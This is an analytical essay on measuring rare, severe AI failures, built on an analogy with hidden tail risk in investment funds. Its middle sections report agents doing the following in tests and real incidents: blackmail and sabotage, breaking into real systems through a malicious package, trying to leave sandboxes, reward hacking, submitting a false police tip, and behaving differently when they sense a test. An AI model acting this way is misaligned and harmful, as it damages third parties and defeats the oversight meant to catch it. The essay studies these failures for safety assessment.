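An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimating less often is an advantage for a developer deciding whether to release a model, though a forecast from a single small sample could still be badly wrong.

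In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues avoided drawing thousands of answers by calculating the probability that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, or one revealing keyword within it. This understates the risk because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But those estimates used 100 to 500 samples per prompt, so the measurable risks ranged only from about 1 in 500 to 1, which leaves less room for large errors. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate smaller risks this way.

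They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice scenarios. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) rather than the questions, across 100,000 examples. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. However, real agents do not choose between two labeled options, so the result may not apply to their behavior in practice.

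The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, over 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-prompt sample. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at such scales, but nobody has measured enough prompts to check.

### Bounds for whole conversations

Harmful behavior often develops over several exchanges. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens by sampling conversations at random. A simulated attacker chooses prompts from a network that links those on related topics. The simplest attacker picks prompts independently, a more capable one follows the links, and the most capable one also uses earlier steps to move toward a harmful result.

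The researchers then use an AI judge to check whether each conversation produced a catastrophic answer, and they calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. If 40 of 50 conversations fail, the 95% interval is 66% to 90%. If none fail, the interval is 0% to about 7%, for much the same reason as in the rule of three.

The article *How catastrophic is your LLM?* reports that under one kind of simulated attack, the lower bound on the failure rate for cybercrime was above 70% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were safer, in Nova's case largely because its built-in filters often blocked the content. These tests are useful for finding frequent failures under attack, but they are not designed to measure a failure that happens once in a million ordinary conversations.

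Another approach starts with a guaranteed safety rate for a single exchange. If each exchange is safe with probability at least 95%, whatever came before, then a conversation of 20 exchanges is safe with probability at least $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a guaranteed rate about twice as high by analyzing how conversations move between topics. The six models in its experiments were safer than guaranteed, so a low guarantee may be due more to a cautious calculation than to a dangerous model.

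### Estimating a tail without finding a failure

If a failure is rare enough, even a good search may never find an example. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the failure's probability from the model's internal structure instead. In the paper's example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1 input in 100 and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability this small, but a tester can calculate it by measuring how often each feature is active.

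The result depends heavily on the features being independent. If all 20 had the same cause and were always active together, the true chance would be 1 in 100. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example of a network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the results match. They always match, but a method that models one layer at a time would treat them as separate coin tosses and estimate the chance at 50%.

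The center hopes to detect models that behave well in testing but intend to cause harm later. Such a model might mistake a test for real use once in a trillion tests, too rarely for testers to see. A method that detected even this small chance of deliberate harm could distinguish the model from a safe one without computing the exact probability. But the center acknowledged that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in its experiments, and that computing such probabilities accurately is infeasible in general.

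*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested related methods on models with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top choice, when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity as if they were independent avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

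Their own method divides the rare event into a series of more common steps. If there are seven steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the previous one has, the rare event has a probability of 1 in 10 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that tends to overestimate could do better. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that method, but using it to compare two models would be misleading if it overestimated the risk of one more than the other.

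### Judges, prompts and tails

All harm estimates depend on the judge, and small mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a prompt with no real risk has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples. With the same judge, a true risk of 1 in a million would appear to be about 100 times its actual size.

Olmo-3-7B's results limit how many false alarms the judge could have raised in Angell and colleagues' main experiment. Only 17.9% of prompts had a flagged answer from this model, so if the false alarm rate were the same for every prompt, it could be no more than about 1 in 50,000. If false alarms were equally rare for the other models, they could explain flagged answers on at most 17.9% of prompts, far below Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%. However, the judge may make more mistakes on a model that often gives vague or partial answers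 than on one that refuses clearly.

The definition of harm can also change after the test. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of toxic stories and then reused the same samples with a broader definition that made toxic stories about 6.6 times as common. Under the broader definition, the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because the less safe variant had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The error of the weighted ensemble's best versions stayed within 3%. Neither method can measure harm that the judge cannot recognize, and the Alignment Research Center warns that a more capable model might choose actions that are harmful in ways the judge would miss.

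Forecasts also depend on who sends the prompts. Suppose ordinary prompts have a risk of 1 in 10 million and attackers' prompts a risk of 1 in 100. If attackers send 1% of all prompts, the average risk is about 1 in 10,000. If they send 5%, the average risk rises to about 1 in 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, but attackers adapt to a model after its release. Pernice and Aranguri suspect that the regular pattern in the forecasts may reflect the mix of prompts more than the randomness of the model's answers.

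A smooth pattern among the ten riskiest prompts may also not hold for rarer ones. Suppose a particular phrase appears in 1 prompt in 50,000 and always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the line through the top ten scores would then not reflect it. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be a risk of about 1 in 3,000, but there would be an 86% chance that at least one of those prompts contained the phrase and made the model fail. The arithmetic errors that Kim and colleagues found show that failures can depend on a single detail of a prompt, though they found them because they varied that detail.

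Most of the evidence that rare failures can be measured with fewer samples comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Importance sampling also needs the probabilities that the original model and its less safe variant assign to each word, and building the variant usually requires the original model's weights. Developers can use the method on their own models, but outside testers usually can't. Jones and colleagues studied commercial models, but with access the public doesn't have.

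Importance sampling is also harder with longer outputs, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token and small differences accumulate. If each ratio independently varies by about 1%, the weight of a 1,000-token answer typically varies by a factor of about 1.4. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, the factor is about 24. Angell and colleagues give formulas for conversations and for models that reason at length, but their experiments covered only single answers from models without extended reasoning.

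## Training studies and reports from real use: do better scores come with fewer rare failures?

An option seller earns steady profits by taking on the risk of a crash, which buyers pay a premium to avoid. Good AI safety scores may have no such link to hidden danger. Training that improves a safety score could also make rare failures less common, or it could remove only the failures that resemble the test. It could also create new severe failures, in which case a good score would be a warning sign, as a very high Sharpe ratio sometimes is. There is some evidence for each possibility, but almost none of it concerns failures as rare as one in 100,000.

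### Training on the test and training on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Anthropic's Claude models not to do harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the fictional test scenarios, a model working as an agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

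The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked far better. The researchers then tried quite different data, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice but takes no actions itself.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
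|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have nearly the same score, but they differed on an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best. Both models started from Sonnet 4, so their capability scores were probably close, and adjusting for capability would not have distinguished them.

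Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

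Other broad training also carried over. Training on both stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The quality of the training data also mattered. Misbehavior on the test rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution.

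Their explanation is that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model acting as an agent was in an unfamiliar situation and fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If one gap in training causes many kinds of failure, filling it should reduce them together, and testing for the common failures would then provide some evidence about the rare ones.

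But all of these are common failures. *The Jerusalem Post* reports that Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail and similar misconduct was as high as 96% in some of the original scenarios. A fall from 22% to 1% doesn't show whether much rarer failures also declined. If a model also has a severe failure with a different cause, which occurs once in 100,000 uses and is unaffected by the training, the share of failures that are severe rises from one in 22,000 to one in 1,000. The average failure becomes more harmful, even though total harm falls.

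Unlike a fund manager who sells options, adding risk to look better, a developer who trains on the test only leaves some risk in place. The better score is misleading only if someone uses it to choose between this model and another. Anthropic's researchers have already looked for behavior that the blackmail test leaves out. Their follow-up describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a person to act on their behalf.

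### The closest thing to an option premium

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in what the instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the internet connected.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed any sign of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was a simulation.

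Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave the first some tasks that the model could not legitimately complete, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the second version's training and penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, and its scores were comparable to those of the earlier Mythos Preview. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

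Here a developer gained something immediately, while the harm barely affected the test results and became visible only in an unusual situation. That is fairly close to selling a put far out of the money. The case also suggests that two models can differ in severe failures without having noticeably different residuals. Their scores differed by no more than ordinary variation between training runs, and adjusting for capability would not have made the difference any clearer.

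Still, the released version improved usability, not the safety score, so someone ranking models by adjusted safety would have had no reason to prefer it. An option seller, by contrast, ranks higher because of the risk it takes.

A developer may be able to have both a usable model and the extra training, whereas a fund can't keep the premium without the risk. Anthropic originally feared that the omitted tasks made the model lazy, but no longer thinks they contributed much to the laziness. Some of the gain in usability may have come from the penalty for unnecessary questions, which Anthropic introduced at the same time.

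To see what the omitted training does, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on more tasks of this kind. It then graded biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence that stands in the way of finishing a task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the saved copy, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the model with the extra training. This is unusually good evidence, because the models share most of their training and a difference in capability is unlikely to explain the gap. But the grades come from scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and they can't be converted into a probability that a model will break into someone's database.

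### Two tests of severe behavior

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests to see how other models would behave. One is a hacking exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as planting a backdoor, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another test consists of ordinary software tasks that a model cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in.

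| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. With eight models, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed, but the data don't suggest that a low rate on one test implies a low rate on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the hacking exercises.

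Severe behavior also depends on more than capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matches or outperforms Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tests but acted harmfully less than half as often. A capability-adjusted score could in principle capture this difference if the underlying test includes situations like those in which the models acted harmfully.

The absolute rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because another AI system ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often users create similar conditions. In the hacking exercise, the models also acted harmfully only when they had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic itself is wary of treating the results as a precise ranking.

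### Can the pursuit of a score create severe failures?

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It is the clearest candidate for a process that produces both good results and severe failures.

Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, then tested it and the eight models in the table in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%). None of the eight released models did so in any run. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a similar finding from a 2025 Anthropic paper, in which an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody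 had trained it to do either.

Reward hacking raises scores on tasks, not on safety tests, but it could improve an adjusted score if it also raised a model's results on capability benchmarks. With the formula from the first section, raising the capability score by 2 and leaving the safety score unchanged changes the residual by −2$b$. The residual therefore goes up if safety falls with capability across the panel, and down if safety rises with capability. For example, if $b$ is −0.02, the residual goes up by 0.04. This possibility follows from the arithmetic, but there is no published case of it.

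The evidence from normal training is weaker and partly reassuring. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes for cases where the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It found such cases in about 0.025% of episodes, or one in 4,000. They were concentrated in computer and website tasks, where the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. If rewards had encouraged the behavior, the rate should have risen.

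Training could still be responsible in a less obvious way. In those episodes the model was in a simulation, so its excuse was correct. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations become too ready to conclude that they are in one. Such a habit does no harm in training, where the websites and credit cards are fake, and does damage only in the rare case when they are real. Checking the training record for harm would then find none, just as checking a fund's record from years without a crash would not reveal how much it could lose in one.

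### Incidents without a denominator

Rare failures do happen in use and testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a webpage-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the break-ins.

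The sensitive form collected tips about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it told the Philadelphia police that it might have seen someone matching a description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

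It is hard to say whether this was a severe failure. The harm was small, mostly because of a spam filter. If the same tip had sent detectives after an innocent person, the harm would have been far worse. Grading by outcome would put these two cases at opposite ends of the scale, even though the model's action was identical.

The October report is a collection of examples, and a rate would require knowing how many similar tasks the models completed without trouble. Where Anthropic does give totals, the result depends almost entirely on what counts as an opportunity to fail:

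| Runs or transcripts counted | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in a UK government hacking test with internet access | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cybersecurity tests in which Claude may have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The top row's figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and cover actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organizations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. With 43 runs, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. The other two rows cover several models and count runs with break-ins. The search of 481 million transcripts included many in which a model had no chance of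 reaching a real system, so its very low rate is not very reassuring. The one-in-five rate is equally unsuitable for predicting how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

None of these counts compares models of equal capability under the same conditions. The models came from different months and training programs, and the more capable ones probably received more of the long, difficult exercises in which the break-ins occurred. A developer that searches half a billion transcripts and publishes the results will also appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. The reports therefore can't show whether models with better capability-adjusted scores have fewer rare failures.

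### Falling failure rates and Anthropic's risk ratings

As noted in the worked calculation, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned release and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic's April 2026 risk document on the model focuses on what an AI with powerful access inside an organization could do, such as tampering with the organization's systems or decisions in ways that lead to serious harm later. That danger depends on the model's access as well as on how often it misbehaves.

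*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives some of the rates. In one test of destructive behavior in coding sessions, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Automated monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses (100 per million) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% (two per million). In these rates, a trivial shortcut counts the same as a dangerous one, so they don't show whether the total risk rose or fell.

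Anthropic has also raised its risk rating while its models' test results improved. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because of uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Yet the newest models did better than Mythos 5 in most of the tests built to replicate those incidents. The higher rating is sensible if the incidents revealed how much the earlier tests had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that misbehavior confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

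Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Test results may therefore not represent behavior in use, but Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

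## Whether the remedies used for funds work for AI safety scores

The remedies for hidden tail risk in funds rely on information that markets usually supply. Losses are measured in dollars, option prices show what investors will pay to avoid a crash, and regulators make large funds disclose some of their holdings. AI testers lack most of this information, but they can run a model as often as their budget allows, whereas a fund has only one history.

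### A safety counterpart of the MPPM

The MPPM averages the power utility of a fund's returns, so large losses count more than proportionally. Power utility suits returns because they multiply from month to month. Harm from separate uses of a model adds up instead, and the matching formula is an exponential average:

$$H_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\theta h_i}\right)$$

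Here $h_i$ is the harm done by response $i$, with a mild failure counted as 1, and $\theta$ is the assessor's aversion to large harms. As $\theta$ approaches zero, $H_\theta$ becomes the ordinary average harm. An assessor with $\theta = 0.001$ considers a coin toss between no harm and a harm of 1,000 to be as bad as a guaranteed harm of 620, while an assessor who cares only about averages would put it at 500.

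In the invented example from the worked calculation, model A fails mildly on 4% of prompts. Model B fails mildly on 3% and severely once in 100,000 uses. A's exponential average is 0.04, and B's depends on how bad a severe failure is:

| Harm of a severe failure | B's average harm | B's exponential average, $\theta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 199 |
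| 20,000 | 0.23 | 8,487 |

Doubling the harm from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies B's average harm by less than two and its exponential average by 43. With the ordinary average, B is the safer model as long as a severe failure is less than 1,000 times as bad as a mild one. That limit falls to about 690 with $\theta = 0.001$ and to 240 with $\theta = 0.01$, so the ranking depends on $\theta$ as well as on the severity weights. Economists can estimate risk aversion from people's financial choices, but there is no comparable evidence for $\theta$, and the people harmed by a model are often not the ones who chose it.

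It is also difficult to measure all harm in one unit. Yu and colleagues tried dollars, with the example of copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo on a medium-sized platform. They multiplied a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that might trigger such a failure (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, or about $1.25 million with their high estimate of damages, $2.9 million per case. The method counts only what a developer might have to pay, so it leaves out harm to victims who never sue.

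Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Experts helped set the severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the scale is better grounded than most, but its worst level counts only ten times as much as the mildest level above zero. On such a scale, B's severe failures would add just 0.0001 to its average harm, and B would rank first no matter how much data the tester collected.

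The same example shows that assessors must choose between harm per use and total harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

The benchmark is the hardest part of the MPPM to replace. The MPPM's guarantee depends on how the market prices crash insurance, but no market prices the trade between fewer mild failures and a higher risk of a severe one. A tester can instead choose a reference, such as the model already in use or a person doing the same job. The formula then compares harms sensibly, but a developer may still be able to raise the score without making the model safer.

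### CVaR for models A and B

CVaR needs no aversion parameter, only a choice of how much of the tail to average. A typical test of 1,000 prompts finds 40 mild failures by A and 30 by B. As noted earlier, the CVaR of the worst 5% (here 50 prompts) then wrongly ranks B as safer. Looking further into the tail widens the true gap without revealing it to the tester:

| Share of cases averaged | A, true | B, true | A, measured | B, measured without a severe failure |
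|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |

A margin of error calculated from the same sample does not solve this. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR to filter a model's answers. The method generates several answers to each prompt and discards those that an automatic rater scores above a cutoff. It uses human ratings to set the cutoff so that CVaR stays below a target with a chosen level of confidence. When B's test contains no severe failure, the paper's formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.78 for B's CVaR, which is less than a third of the true value and slightly below A's measured CVaR. The paper's guarantee applies to large samples and assumes that losses have a maximum. A sample of 1,000 is large enough for ordinary ratings but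 not for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

A bound that holds for any sample size has to use the maximum loss explicitly. According to *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019), if losses cannot exceed $b$ in size, the chance of underestimating the CVaR of the worst 5% by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$3\exp\left(-\frac{0.05\,n\,(\varepsilon/b)^2}{9+1.6\,\varepsilon/b}\right)$$

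The true gap between A and B is 1.8. To be 95% sure of not underestimating B's CVaR by that much, a tester who assumes a maximum harm of 10,000 would need about 23 billion prompts. With a maximum of 1,000, the tester would need about 230 million. The bound behind these figures is very cautious because it doesn't account for how rare the large losses are. But without an assumed maximum, no number of clean tests can put an upper limit on CVaR.

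*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) shows that a limit on CVaR can fail to restrain a trader who does not bear extreme losses. Suppose the trader sells insurance against an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and charges 3 cents per dollar insured, which is 30 times the expected payout. Ignoring interest, the trader's average loss per dollar insured in the worst 5% of cases is 0.001/0.05 − 0.03 = −0.01, a gain of 1 cent. The limit therefore allows the trader to sell any amount of this insurance.

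If every payoff is for sale, the problem arises whenever the market overprices some outcome by a factor of at least one divided by the share of cases averaged, which is 20 when the share is 5%. For real S&P 500 options, Armstrong and Brigo found that whether the problem arose depended heavily on the assumed probabilities. Under some reasonable models with fat tails, even a limit on a very small share of worst cases failed. A limit on expected utility works if larger losses count more than proportionally, as they do in the exponential average. Another remedy, from *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020), is to enforce the CVaR limit throughout the trading period instead of once at the start.

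A safety score avoids this weakness as long as it never counts benefits as negative harm, because otherwise useful answers among the worst 5% could cancel out a rare catastrophe. Developers can also keep measuring a model's failures after releasing it, which is roughly like enforcing a limit on a fund continuously.

### No measure of the observed losses can solve the problem

These examples are cases of a general result. Sort the $n$ losses observed for each model from smallest to largest, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_n$ for A and $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ for B, and suppose that B's loss is no larger than A's at any rank, so $b_k \le a_k$ for every $k$. Let $M$ be any measure of danger that depends only on the list of losses and never falls when one of them rises. Now replace B's losses with A's, one at a time. Each replacement raises a loss or leaves it unchanged, so

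$$M(b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n) \le M(a_1, b_2, \dots, b_n) \le \dots \le M(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n)$$

In a typical test with 1,000 prompts, A's sorted list is 960 zeros and 40 ones, and B's is 970 zeros and 30 ones, so the condition holds and the measure cannot rank B as more dangerous than A. If the two models' failures are independent, the condition holds in about 89% of such tests.

The result applies to the average, the maximum, the exponential average and CVaR at every level. Chen and colleagues point out that averages, quantiles and CVaR are all weighted averages of the sorted losses, and the result applies to every such weighted average. It still applies after a capability adjustment if the models are equally capable, because the adjustment then changes both scores by the same amount. Adding the upper bound from the rule of three doesn't help, because both models have had the same number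 of clean trials and so get the same bound.

A measure can avoid the result by extrapolating. The extreme-value forecasts described earlier fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts, and the slope depends on how far apart their risks are. If B's ten highest risks are all lower than A's but much more spread out, the forecast for a million prompts can be higher for B. The extra information comes from the assumption that the line continues and from estimates of each prompt's risk, which a list of passes and failures does not contain.

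### A counterpart to the test of long records

Foster and Young's test for funds works because a manager without skill has at most a $1/C$ chance of ever multiplying a fund by $C$ relative to its benchmark. The same mathematics can test a claim about a model's failure rate. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so a tester who gets there can reject the claim at the 5% level.

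A tester can bet 1 dollar against the claim that a model fails severely on at least one in 100,000 prompts. The simplest bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.99999 after each clean prompt and loses everything after a severe failure. An unskilled fund manager uses the same gamble, with much larger steps, to imitate skill. After 1,000 clean prompts the tester has 1.01 dollars, which is almost no evidence against the claim. Reaching 20 dollars takes 299,572 clean prompts, the same number as under the rule of three.

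Unlike a fixed test, a betting test lets the tester choose a more forgiving bet and stop at any time. A bet designed for a model that fails severely once in 200,000 prompts loses only half the stake at each severe failure. To pass, a model needs about 599,000 clean prompts, plus another 139,000 for every severe failure. A model with the failure rate the bet was designed for would typically pass after about 2 million prompts. In a fixed test of 300,000 prompts that allows no severe failures, the same model would fail the test 78% of the time.

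Picking the best of many candidates requires stronger evidence, as it does for funds. Foster and colleagues describe the standard correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best record would need to reach 400 dollars instead of 20. With the simplest bet, that takes about 599,000 clean prompts for the chosen version.

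In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use such bets in audits where each result helps the auditor decide what to test next. With ordinary statistics, an auditor who keeps checking the p-value will eventually reject even a true claim. Their method controls the error rate and sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations.

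The audit can miss a rare but disastrous failure because it looks for common weaknesses. It tests whether the model meets a minimum standard on every group of inputs above a chosen size. If the minimum size is 1% of inputs, a phrase that appears in 1 prompt in 50,000 is too rare to count as a group, even if it always causes a disaster. Zhou and colleagues also stress that finding a weak group proves the model is not robust, but passing the audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find one. A pass supports a general claim of robustness only if the strategy is guaranteed to eventually find a weak group when one exists.

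*CELEUS* (2026) applies the same kind of bet to a model's average risk and chooses the most informative prompts so that fewer are needed. It also requires the tester to state the smallest and largest possible loss in advance.

Because a model's residual shifts when other models join the panel, a sequential test should target the model's own failure rate instead.

### Where the missing information could come from

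If the observed losses favor the wrong model, the tester needs more data, an assumption or a different kind of evidence:

| Source | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Far more samples | Computing power and an automatic judge | Failures on prompts unlike those tested |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each answer, and a less safe variant of the model | Failures that the variant rarely produces |
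| Forecasts | The risks of many prompts like those in real use | Failures that do not follow the fitted pattern |
| Searches for failing inputs | Skilled people or programs | Failures that nobody thought to look for |
| Inspecting the model's internals | The model's weights and a way to interpret them | Anything the interpretation leaves out |

Taking more samples is a remedy available for AI models but not for funds, since a fund would need 25,000 years to produce 300,000 monthly returns. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million answers from each of five models, enough to expect about 31 cases per model of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. But all the answers were to 313 harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about the risk that an agent will delete a database while doing ordinary work.

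Importance sampling needs fewer samples but more access to the model. Angell and colleagues made their less safe variants by activation steering. They took the difference between a model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added it while the model was writing. They also blended in the original model's predictions, or let the variant write only the first few words, to keep its answers close to what the original might write. Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model, but the tester must still be able to pause and copy unfinished answers.

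Searching for inputs that make a model fail is the most efficient way to show that it is dangerous, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is safe. The Alignment Research Center lists three reasons why a model might pass such a search and still cause a catastrophe: users may try inputs the searchers never considered, attackers may put more resources into their search than the developer did, and the model may deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training.

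All five sources also need a way to recognize a severe failure. The center wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger, but it says it does not yet know how to build one.

### Fund holdings and model internals
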